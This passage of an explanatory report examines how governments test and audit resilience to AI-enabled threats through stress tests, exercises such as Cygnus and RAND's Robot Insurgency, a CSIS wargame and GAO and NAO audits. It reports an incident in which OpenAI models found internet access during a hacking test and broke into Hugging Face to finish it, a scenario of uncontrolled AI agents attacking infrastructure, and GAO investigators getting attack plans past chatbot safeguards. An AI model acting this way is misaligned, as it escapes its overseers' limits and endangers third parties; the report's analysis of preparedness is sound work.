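| AI traders selling together | No test of real firms | Simulations with other central banks | The same undecided exercise |
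| AI-enabled attack on many firms | Three written scenarios; a simulated cloud failure | Changes to CBEST | Rehearsal for authorities in December; AI scenario in the 2027 cyber test |

The MPs were largely right about testing. Most of the work described in the letter was useful, but it was not a test that a bank could fail. The 2027 cyber test looks like the first in which the Bank itself will confront firms with an attack using the most capable AI, and it comes more than a year after the Committee called for testing. The Bank has a good defence on share prices because its general tests already covered the damage. The Treasury met part of the other demand early, though whether four cloud companies count as "the major AI and cloud providers" depends on how heavily the financial sector comes to rely on the AI developers.

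Britain's payment and trading infrastructure kept working through volatile markets over the previous year, which the Bank of England (2026) attributed to its supervision and stress tests. They may well have helped, but the shocks may also have been mild.

### European cyber tests

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, ran a cyber stress test on 109 of them in 2024. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The banks had to explain how they would respond and recover, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and show the ECB evidence of the results. The ECB found that the banks had plans but still needed to improve.

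A test that skips the break-in works well for AI attacks, because recovery is much the same whoever the attacker is, as with the hospitals. But the ECB tested each bank's recovery separately, so the test couldn't show whether all 109 banks could recover in the same week with the same few specialists. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned about heavy reliance on a small group of outside suppliers.

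European Union law now also requires the most important financial firms to undergo live hacking tests, generally every three years. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time, so supervisors may need to repeat the most relevant parts of the tests more often.

### Power, health and telecoms

The procedure should work in other sectors, and some already use a version of it. Power engineers commonly plan a grid to survive the sudden loss of any one major component. This works well for accidents, but attackers with AI agents might disable several at once. A grid with 100 major components has 100 possible single failures but about 75 million possible combinations of five. Engineers can't study every large combination in detail, so it makes more sense to run a reverse test and look for the smallest set of failures that would cause a national blackout.

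An equivalent of capital is harder to find. Banks' losses are all in money, so a supervisor can compare a bad mortgage with a bad investment. Electricity companies, telecoms companies and hospitals can count the power they failed to supply, the emergency calls that didn't connect and the urgent patients they couldn't treat, but there is no obvious way to add these together. A government could still ask each sector what share of its normal service it could provide on the first day and how many hours it would need to get back to a set level. That level should differ between sectors, because a phone network that connects 80% of emergency calls is doing much worse than a clinic that keeps 80% of its routine appointments.

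Responsibility is often split between several regulators, ministries and local bodies. A telecoms regulator may have no authority over the electricity company whose failure would shut down the phone masts, and that company's engineers may need the phones to restore power. Testing each sector separately would miss this mutual dependence. A joint test needs one body that can choose the scenario, demand data from all the companies and decide who must fix what.

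The last of these powers matters most, and it depends on money. The Bank can tell a failing bank to raise funds from its shareholders or stop paying dividends. A public hospital that fails has no shareholders, and closing it would harm the patients the test was meant to protect. The money to fix its problems has to come from a public budget, so the finance ministry should agree to set funds aside before the test starts, or the hospital may fail the same test the next year.

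Britain's oversight of cloud companies has a similar gap, because regulators can check only the services those companies provide to financial firms. A hospital that rents computers from the same company may benefit if the company improves its systems for everyone, but no financial regulator will check how long the hospital would be without its records if the service failed.

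## Running exercises and judging what they show

A bank's stress test produces figures such as the capital the bank would have left. In most crises the outcome also depends on whether people can find one another, agree who is in charge and decide in time, which a balance sheet doesn't show. An exercise tests this by having them respond to an invented crisis. Governments have run exercises for epidemics, disasters and wars for decades, so researchers can compare the findings of some with what happened later.

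### Four kinds of exercise

American government guidance, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, separates exercises in which people talk from exercises in which people act. These are four of the main types, applied to the attack on forty hospitals:

| Type | What happens | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Ministers and hospital managers talk through the attack in one room | Whether they know the plan, who has which powers, and where they disagree |
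| War game | One team defends the hospitals and another plays the criminals, each reacting to the other | How an attacker might adapt to the defence |
| Functional exercise | Control rooms and managers do their real jobs, but the attack and the patients are simulated | How fast warnings and decisions travel |
| Full-scale exercise | Hospitals switch off their records and ambulances move volunteers playing patients | Whether the physical arrangements work |

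A functional exercise can test whether the duty officer answers the phone at night, which a tabletop exercise can't do because the officer is already in the room. For cyberattacks, organisers often use a *cyber range*, an isolated copy of a network that attackers can damage safely. At the Balikatan military exercise in the Philippines in spring 2026, defenders from seven nations faced a live team of attackers on such a range, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. A range can show how long trained people take to notice an intruder, but not whether their own networks would have produced an alert.

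Taiwan went further in August 2026 by disrupting a real service, limiting internet access during its annual war games for the first time (Lee 2026, *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility*). *Taiwan's internet blackout drill tests cyberattack readiness* (Yip 2026) reports that the government slowed mobile internet and the public showed limited urgency. The drill left out the south and east of the island, which have important military and industrial sites, so it gave no evidence about how those areas would cope. It also tested only slow internet, which is much easier to live with than none.

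It makes sense to start with the cheaper types of exercise, because practising ambulance movements is of little use until ministries agree who can order them. Taiwan uses several types together. One summer, more than 370 officials worked through a simulated blockade, earthquake, hijacking of television broadcasts and bank run, according to AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026). The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that in 2025 the government merged its air-raid and disaster drills and held them alongside the military exercise.

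### Turning an exercise into a test

Many exercises are mainly training. People learn the plan and meet colleagues they will need in a crisis, which is useful but produces no result that anyone could check. An exercise that is also meant to provide evidence needs more preparation:

1. Name the capability under test. "Responding to a cyberattack" is too broad, but "moving intensive care patients out of a hospital that has lost its records" is narrow enough to fail.
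2. Set the pass mark before the exercise, preferably as a time or a number.
3. Invite the people who would really be in post, including the deputy who covers weekends.
4. Add surprises the players haven't seen, such as a false report or the sudden loss of the person everyone is relying on.
5. Use observers who don't work for the organisation and who write down times and decisions as they happen.
6. Give every failure an owner and a deadline, then run the failed part again.

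Time to decision is a good pass mark because observers can split it into parts. Suppose a health ministry must order patient transfers within 120 minutes of the first report. In the exercise, staff take 20 minutes to recognise the problem, 70 to find someone with the power to give the order, 25 to decide and 45 to get the order to the ambulance services. The total is 160 minutes, so the ministry fails. Recognising the problem sooner or holding a quicker meeting would help only a little, but a deputy with written authority to act might save an hour. A fast decision can be a bad one, so observers should also record what the players knew when they made it.

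Other results need judgment. The American guidance has evaluators give each capability one of four grades: performed without challenges, performed with some challenges, performed with major challenges, or unable to be performed. Such grades are reliable only if observers agree, and the raw rate of agreement can overstate how reliable they are. Suppose two observers each mark 40 of 50 tasks as done, and they agree on 36 tasks, or 72%. If each had picked 40 tasks at random, they would still have agreed on about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so their agreement mostly reflects how often both gave good marks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which here gives 0.04 / 0.32, or about 0.13. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

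The third step is often the hardest because ministers are busy. If a junior official plays the health secretary, the exercise can still test the plan, but it gives almost no evidence of what the health secretary would do.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of how Britain would cope with a severe flu pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when hospitals were already overwhelmed. Ministers held simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The exercise report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

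Some of the lessons were prescient. Local officials doubted that care homes could support the patients whom hospitals planned to discharge to free up beds. In spring 2020 hospitals discharged large numbers of patients to care homes, and many residents died of COVID-19, though an exercise could not have determined how many of those deaths the discharges caused.

Cygnus taught much less about stopping the virus. Its scenario started after flu had already spread everywhere, so players had no reason to practise mass testing, contact tracing or closing the borders, and nobody tested a national lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Alice, an exercise held the same year as Cygnus, had come closer because it dealt with MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Its participants asked for work on quarantine and on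 what South Korea had learned from its own MERS outbreak, but Alice was far smaller than Cygnus and had little influence on the plans. Participants in an exercise can therefore foresee a problem that the government as a whole does not.

The inquiry heard that by June 2020 the government had finished work on eight of the 22 Cygnus lessons, or 36%. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. Cygnus did lead to draft emergency legislation, which helped officials write the Coronavirus Act quickly in 2020. A count of finished lessons treats them all alike, so a government that had completed the eight easiest would get the same 36% as one that had completed the eight most important. Cygnus simulated a flu pandemic, so even finishing all 22 lessons would have given Britain a better plan for flu, not for a coronavirus.

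The public couldn't check the score until a newspaper published a leaked copy of the report in May 2020. The government released it that October, four years after the exercise. The inquiry recommended that governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six.

### Crimson Contagion

The Department of Health and Human Services ran the American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, in stages from January to August 2019, just before the pandemic. Twelve states took part, along with many federal agencies, hospitals and companies. In the scenario, travellers brought a new flu virus from China, and US officials first identified it in Chicago. The planners forecast that 110 million people would fall ill and 586,000 would die.

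The after-action findings closely matched the problems of the following spring. In the exercise, officials were unsure which agency led the response, states received conflicting advice, such as on closing schools, and the country couldn't quickly make or buy enough masks and ventilators. In March 2020 the White House moved the lead from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in the middle of the crisis. The forecast of deaths was also close to the official American COVID-19 toll, which passed 586,000 in the spring of 2021, but the match was partly luck because the viruses differed in how they spread and how deadly they were.

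A flu scenario gave players little reason to practise developing and distributing a reliable test for an unfamiliar virus, which was the first thing to go wrong in early 2020. This weakness left the United States with few tests per case, even though it had the best detection score in the world.

The two exercises, or at least the American one, are weaker evidence of neglect than people often suggest. Britain had more than three years between Cygnus and its first COVID-19 cases. The United States had about five months after Crimson Contagion ended, which was long enough to settle who was in charge but too short to build a mask factory. But many of the American problems were old. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed a decade of exercises and real incidents involving biological threats and found that the agencies did not routinely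 work together to look for patterns in the results or find the root causes. The draft report on Crimson Contagion was marked not for disclosure, and most people learned of it from *The New York Times* in March 2020.

### The first AI exercises

America's CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency didn't disclose the simulated incident and called this standard practice. An official said only that the exercise explored the "threats we are seeing now". According to SecurityWeek, it looked at response plans and at how government, companies and foreign partners would share information. CISA planned to write a joint playbook and test it in a second exercise, which it held in September 2024. It published the playbook the following January.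 Without the scenario or the results, outsiders can't tell whether the second group did better than the first.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence designed. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) In each two-hour run, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

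In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second half, set a week later, investigators have found that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

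All four groups got stuck on who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different suspects conflicted. If China was responsible, participants saw the attack as an act of war that called for military moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They found some steps worth taking in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have reached.

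The groups also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but didn't know which those were, whether the government could do it, or how to work with the many companies involved. They asked for backup systems, a prepared line of communication with China about runaway AI, and a response plan written before the crisis. Only one group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the phones and networks they needed to coordinate. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and they disagreed on whether to encourage people to destroy suspect machines themselves.

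How far these results apply to a real government depends on who was in the room:

| Run | Players | Current or former US officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Officials made up 17 of the 50 players, and 11 of them were in one run. When all four groups ask for the same thing, their agreement is mildly reassuring because the groups were so different. But they all had the same briefing, and Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. The exercise, which was never meant to be a pass-or-fail test, produces a good list of what intelligent people find missing when they first meet the problem. That list could contribute to the checklist for AI emergencies described earlier.

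### Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives played a war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Republicans and Democrats together played the US government. An AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, describes the rules and moves.

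The game is set in summer 2027, when Chinese forces have effectively quarantined Taiwan, and Beijing wants to slow the movement of American troops and supplies. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, ships' tracking systems, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and data: stolen logins, misinformation, false sensor readings, logistics software and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

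| Move | What the members of Congress did | How the AI agent responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread their defences over old and new targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but not the commercial services behind them | Attacked the ports again, plus logistics software and IT suppliers |
| 3 | Kept defending a wide range of targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software and corrupted the data that planners use |

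CSIS reasonably concludes that the government should protect the software and suppliers that ports depend on as well as the ports. But the rules made some defeats almost certain. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 20 tokens to spread over the ten targets. The four least-defended targets hold at most 8 of the defender's tokens between them, because an even spread would put 2 on each. An attacker who can see the defence can always win these four by placing 3 more tokens than the defender on each, which takes at most 8 + (4 × 3) = 20 tokens. The informative result is which targets the politicians chose to leave exposed.

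CSIS also says the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One game can't show that, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done. The agent learned partly from documented operations, so it may be a poor guide to operations that nobody has detected. One advantage of an AI opponent over a human team is that it can play the same game hundreds of times against different defences. CSIS suggests that Congress use such agents to test bills while drafting them.

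Reporters had to leave before play began so that members of Congress could speak freely, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Public accounts of the play therefore come mostly from the organisers and from Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he concludes from the game that the United States needs a decisive lead in AI, and he calls Taiwan "ill-prepared". He may be right on both points, but the game tested neither, because nobody played Taiwan and the game didn't compare a United States that was ahead in AI with one that was behind. Exercises can easily leave players more confident of what they already believed.

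The organisers of a second Taiwan simulation, reported in October, had a different worry. They said Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Such attacks may be the harder case for a government because there is no obvious moment to respond.

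China features in much of this work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, a report on another American tabletop exercise, cites tension with China and the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon as the reason for holding it. The report concludes that basic resilience may work better than defending against every possible attack. Using the same adversary in several exercises doesn't make that adversary more likely to attack, and Defense One notes that American intelligence agencies don't think China plans to invade Taiwan in 2027. An unlikely scenario can still be worth playing, but a country that always rehearses the same one may neglect fraud, biological attacks and criminals without government backing.

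### The companies' "day after"

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They mostly expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

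The planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. They assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI. An exercise like this tests how well a company would protect its political position, but not whether it could stop its own agents or how soon it would warn the victims. The companies may well practise those things too, and their security teams have good reasons not to publish the details. A regulator could still ask each company how much time passed in its exercises between the first alert and a call to the government, and compare that with real cases such as the 81 days in Philadelphia.

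### When the scenario is wrong

Like a clean recovery test, an exercise that goes well rules out only fairly high rates of failure, and only for the disruptions the organisers thought to simulate. The larger risk may be choosing the wrong kind of scenario. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both prepared for a flu pandemic, but the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

AI scenarios could go wrong in the same way. In RAND's version, investigators take a week to trace an obvious and deadly attack to AI agents whose motives nobody understands. Participants wanted to know more about the psychology of a rogue AI. CSIS describes a quite different real incident from July 2026. During a hacking test, OpenAI's models found internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, simply to complete the test. Nobody was hurt. In other real cases, nobody noticed the problem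 for weeks. A government that had practised only the Los Angeles scenario would be ready to argue about who was behind an attack, but not to search old logs for something that had looked like ordinary traffic.

Severe scenarios are still worth including, since early incidents may be a poor guide to later ones. Smith and colleagues emphasise loss of control because the harm could be very large, although they acknowledge that it is unclear what form it would take. Exercises can allow for this uncertainty by practising the steps that many scenarios share: reaching someone with authority, communicating without the usual networks, switching to backups and telling the public what is known. They can also vary the structure of scenarios as well as the details, so that some begin with a faint signal and others with a disaster. In November 2026 a committee of the House of Lords also criticised British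 plans because they treat emergencies one at a time, when crises can cascade. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) reports that the committee wants national, regional and local plans to work together and be regularly tested.

Some threats hardly suit exercises. A two-hour meeting can cover a week-long cyberattack, but it can't reproduce the gradual loss of clerical jobs over five years. Officials could still rehearse particular decisions within that period, such as what they would do if unemployment benefit claims doubled in a month.

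### Do exercises improve later performance?

There is fairly good evidence that exercises teach people something. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, a 2017 review, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues found that participants generally came away more confident and better informed about emergency plans, and that exercises exposed gaps. Much of this evidence comes from participants' own reports soon after the exercise. Few studies followed them into a real emergency to see whether their confidence helped or was misplaced.

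The best evidence on exercises concerns the debrief afterwards. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples and found that structured debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with no debrief. The effect was 0.67 standard deviations, which would put a typical debriefed group ahead of about three-quarters of groups without one. Those studies mostly covered tasks that people soon repeated, while a national AI emergency might come years after the exercise. If a quarter of officials change jobs each year, only 42% of those who took part will still be in post three years later (0.75³). This supports running short, frequent exercises alongside the large ones, and RAND's format would suit them because players don't need to prepare.

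Real emergencies provide mixed evidence on whether exercises help. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, health staff who had previously taken part in exercises told researchers they had felt better prepared. But the public inquiry found that an exercise a year earlier had exposed poor communication between the police control room and the other emergency services. The organisations hadn't fixed the problem, and communication broke down again on the night of the attack.

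Exercises could also show which preparations are worth buying. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their scenario with changes, such as letting players identify an attacker quickly. Suppose eight similar groups play, four of them chosen by lottery to have that ability, and exactly four groups agree on a workable response in time. If the ability made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that those were the four groups that had it. With six groups, three of them given the ability, the chance of an equally perfect match would be 1 in 20. Eight runs of a two-hour exercise cost very little compared with a national system for tracing AI attacks, so it would be sensible to run them before deciding whether to build one.

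## Auditing a government's preparedness

By June 2020 the British government had not finished implementing most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus, and Parliament had no easy way of knowing. An *audit* is an independent check of an organisation against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor collects, and it can uncover unfinished work like this earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) conducts audits for the US Congress, and the National Audit Office (NAO) does so for the British Parliament.

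### From criterion to follow-up

Suppose a health ministry requires every hospital to restore its records from offline backups once a year, within 24 hours. That requirement is the audit criterion. The auditor picks 30 of the country's 200 hospitals at random, asks for the logs of their last restoration and watches a few hospitals do it again. The auditor finds that only 18 of the 30, or 60%, can show that they met the requirement. Because the sample is small, the share for all 200 hospitals could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%.

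A good finding also explains the cause. If hospitals skip trial restorations because their contractors charge extra for them, telling 12 hospitals to try harder will achieve little. The auditor would do better to recommend that the ministry write one free trial a year into the standard contract. A year later, the auditor asks for the new contract and keeps the recommendation open until it arrives.

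Auditors usually take their criteria from laws, official guidance or the government's own promises. A ministry that had never set a backup rule could not be found to have broken one. This is a serious problem for AI because governments have set few such rules.

The evidence can come from very different places:

| Design | What the auditor examines | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Plans and risk assessments | Whether they are correct, and whether anyone would follow them |
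| Technical inspection | Working systems | The systems nobody inspected, and anything that has changed since |
| Covert test | A service, without warning its provider | How it would cope with other attempts |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Witnesses, written evidence, visits | Whatever the witnesses don't know or won't say |

An inquiry isn't strictly an audit, because its members may choose their criteria after hearing the evidence. That freedom also lets them ask much broader questions.

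### Seventeen assessments, none complete

In October 2023 President Biden gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure they oversee, such as water, energy and food. The agencies delivered 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reviews them.

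No official standard existed for a good AI risk assessment, so GAO developed its own criteria. It reviewed federal guidance on assessing AI and computer risks and identified six activities that any sound assessment should include. Experts inside and outside GAO, including people from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), checked the list. DHS had written the agencies' instructions and was itself being audited, so consulting it could have weakened the criteria, but no assessment met all six.

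| Activity | Fully done | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks, including how likely they are | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 | All 17 fell short |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those remedies to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

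The agencies fully completed 48 of the 102 activities, or 47%, but a government needs the remaining activities to decide what to fix first. The agencies could describe how their sectors used AI and list sensible precautions, such as a switch to turn off a compromised system, but only one of the 17 assessments gave the likelihood of the risks it described.

Likelihood can change how risks rank. For example, a hypothetical water company might face two possible AI failures. One would cost $100 million and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, while the other would cost $5 million and has a 50% chance. The first ranks far higher by impact, but the second has the larger expected yearly loss, at $2.5 million compared with $1 million.

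The agencies blamed the short deadline and a lack of data on a fast-changing technology. GAO found a more useful explanation in the DHS template that most agencies had followed, which did not require them to assess likelihood or the level of risk, or to match remedies to risks. GAO therefore made one recommendation, that DHS quickly fix its guidance and share it with every agency.

AI failures in dams and power stations have been so rare that their likelihood is hard to estimate. An agency could meet the criterion by writing "5%" with no basis, and a document review might not catch it. Still, a rough estimate with reasons is better than a blank, because others can dispute it and the agency can later compare it with events. DHS's revised template of August 2024 allowed for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

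DHS agreed with the recommendation and expected to carry it out by 31 March 2025. In July 2026 GAO still listed it as open, with a new target date of 31 March 2027. According to DHS, a March 2025 executive order paused the national policy behind this work while the government reviews it, and nobody can develop new sector assessments until the review ends. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order requiring the yearly assessments.

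The recommendation only requires better guidance. Even if DHS meets the new date, the agencies would still have to write better assessments, and the companies that run the power stations and waterworks would have to act on them.

### Inspecting the computers

An inspector who examines a department's systems directly depends less on what the department writes about them. Under Britain's GovAssure scheme, independent reviewers check how well government departments protect their most important IT systems. *Government cyber resilience*, published by the National Audit Office in January 2025, drew on reviews of 58 critical systems. The reviews found significant gaps, with several basic protections at a low level across departments.

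The NAO also reported that departments were using at least 228 *legacy* systems, outdated ones that are hard to maintain or protect, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. Some may be well isolated and fairly safe, but a minister with a limited budget can't tell which. This was harder to fix because one in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24.

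The 58 results can't be extended to the rest of the government's computers, because the systems were not a random sample. Departments probably protect their critical systems better than their ordinary ones, and attackers sometimes get in through an ordinary one.

Two years later, the government has more ways to track the problem, but there is little public evidence that it has shrunk. The government published a plan for its own cyber security in January 2026. In May, Emran Mian, the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, about its recommendations on AI in government. Several of those recommendations concerned old IT. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), departments will report every six months on the money set aside for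 repairs, and will increasingly use the GovAssure results to decide what to repair first. But a reliable way of measuring what legacy systems cost, due in January 2026, had been delayed until the autumn, which Mian attributed to limited resources and reorganisation.

Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, later told a House of Lords committee that the public sector faces "critically high" risks and has "extremely low levels of resilience". Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, also reports that Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans were not adequate to the threat. Officials rarely speak so plainly in public, but their testimony isn't a second inspection, and Brunton-Spall may have been relying on the same reviews that the NAO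 used.

To find out whether security has improved, reviewers would need to recheck some of the original 58 systems as well as inspect new ones. If they inspected only new systems and found more gaps, nobody could tell whether security had got worse or the new systems were weaker to begin with. Departments might fix the original systems and neglect the rest if reviewers rechecked only those.

### Asking a chatbot for an attack plan

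Departments know when inspectors are coming, but a covert test gives no warning to them or to the companies whose products the investigators use. GAO took this approach to public chatbots in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November. As the title indicates, its investigators produced attack plans that GAO judged viable. They used Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and got the plans despite the products' safeguards, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

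This is strong evidence that the safeguards can fail. It's weaker evidence about how much the chatbots add to the danger, because a determined person might produce a viable plan without them. An auditor could measure the chatbots' contribution by adding a comparison group. Suppose 20 investigators use a chatbot and 20 use only a search engine, and experts grade the plans without knowing which is which. If 12 of the chatbot plans and 9 of the others are viable, AI raised the success rate from 45% to 60%. That would still be worrying, but less so than the 60% reported without a comparison.

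An attacker with a viable plan still has to obtain materials, avoid the attention of the police and other people, and get past whatever protects the target. How much harm the attack does then depends on ambulances and hospitals. GAO's test covers only the companies' defences, so a country could do badly on it and still be hard to attack. A country could also do well on it and be easy to attack, if criminals can use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

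Auditors could extend the method to national resilience. Investigators could, with the police's knowledge, try to buy the materials that such a plan calls for and record how many sellers refuse and how many report the order. In a similar test, 2 of 38 DNA suppliers stopped a dangerous order. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to GAO about terrorists' use of AI, including agents and mass-produced propaganda. Answering a question that broad would take evidence from police and intelligence agencies as well as from chatbots.

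GAO dated its report on the chatbots 16 October, 33 days before its public release. There is good reason for such a delay, since it gives companies a chance to fix flaws, but the results may no longer describe the current products.

### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, a group of 12 peers, published *Are we ready?* (2026) two days before GAO released its findings. The committee took evidence from witnesses, visited Finland and the UK government's National Situation Centre, held a discussion with university students and took part in a simulated crisis. It concluded that the United Kingdom was underprepared and that the government "appears complacent".

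The committee's summary mentions AI only briefly, mainly in a remark by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The head of MI5 is well placed to know, but the committee did not measure this effect. Its advice on new threats is more useful. *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), a summary for the consultancy SAMI, explains that the committee wants the government to include emerging risks in its risk assessments, plans and exercises as soon as it identifies them, and to adapt its capabilities as the threat develops. An auditor could check this by choosing a few AI threats that officials have described publicly and asking which plans and exercises now include them.

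The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants shared databases that would help the authorities find vulnerable people in an emergency. If an attack cuts off the power, the electricity company may know which customers rely on medical equipment at home, and the council may know who receives home care, but neither has the full list. The government could measure progress by sampling people who would need help and counting how many the local authorities can identify within an hour. A combined list would also be very valuable to fraudsters and hackers, who are among the threats it is meant to protect people from.

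EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026) reports that the Lords committee wants the Cabinet Office to produce a single national strategy, with common standards and measurable objectives, within six months. For auditors, this is the committee's most important request. The committee also wants a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests, a yearly statement to Parliament by the prime minister, and publication of how well the country meets NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness, which Britain accepted in 2016. The requirements cover continuity of government, energy, movements of people, food and water, mass casualties, communications and transport. None of them is about AI, but a large AI-enabled attack would test several at once.

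The existing rule that suppliers of some hospital medicines must hold an eight-week buffer stock is a good example of a measurable objective. An auditor could count the stocks and publish the share of medicines that meet the target, which wouldn't be possible with an objective like "improve the resilience of medicine supply". According to EconoTimes, the committee found that the rule leaves out other medicines and that not all suppliers comply.

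Inquiries check the sources of their numbers less carefully than audits do. The committee's summary gives £14.7 billion as the yearly cost of recovering from cyberattacks. EconoTimes describes the same figure as the estimated cost of significant cyberattacks to British businesses. That would normally include lost sales as well as repairs, and exclude hospitals and councils. An auditor would have to establish which description was right before using the figure.

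A committee's conclusions have some force because ministers normally have to answer them in writing. The Cabinet Office first responded that it would carefully review the report, Martin says. In October the Lords had also defeated the government by voting to require regular reviews of whether its cyber security bill was working. Legally required reviews would be harder to forget than a committee's advice.

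### What nobody has audited

No government appears to have published an audit of its overall readiness for advanced AI. Existing audits are narrower. For example, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) examines agencies' own use of AI, and found that 11 of them reported 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. This information helps in managing the agencies and suggests how quickly they are coming to depend on AI, but it doesn't show how they would cope if the AI failed or someone turned it against them.

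Two British parliamentary committees each covered part of this subject in the same week. A Lords committee examined national resilience but said little about AI. Two days later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined AI safety and concluded that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It lists ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI, including the lack of a legal power to examine models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of compulsory incident reports and of a power to stop a dangerous system. Several of these gaps would also appear on the checklist for AI emergencies described earlier.

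The Commons committee's list begins with defining the harms and the acceptable risks. A national audit would also need these definitions to judge whether the government's promises were enough, as well as whether it kept them. Access is another obstacle, since public auditors can usually demand documents from a ministry but not from an AI company.

The UK government has some tools of its own. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the new resilience action plan would begin with continuous assessment of how resilient the country is, according to the debate record republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). A year later the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published five scenarios for the future of AI so that officials could test their policies against each one (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Both could help an auditor,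 who could, for instance, ask a department which of its policies failed in which scenario and what it changed as a result. But officials who test their own policies are not independent, and outsiders can't check a continuous assessment if the results stay inside the government.

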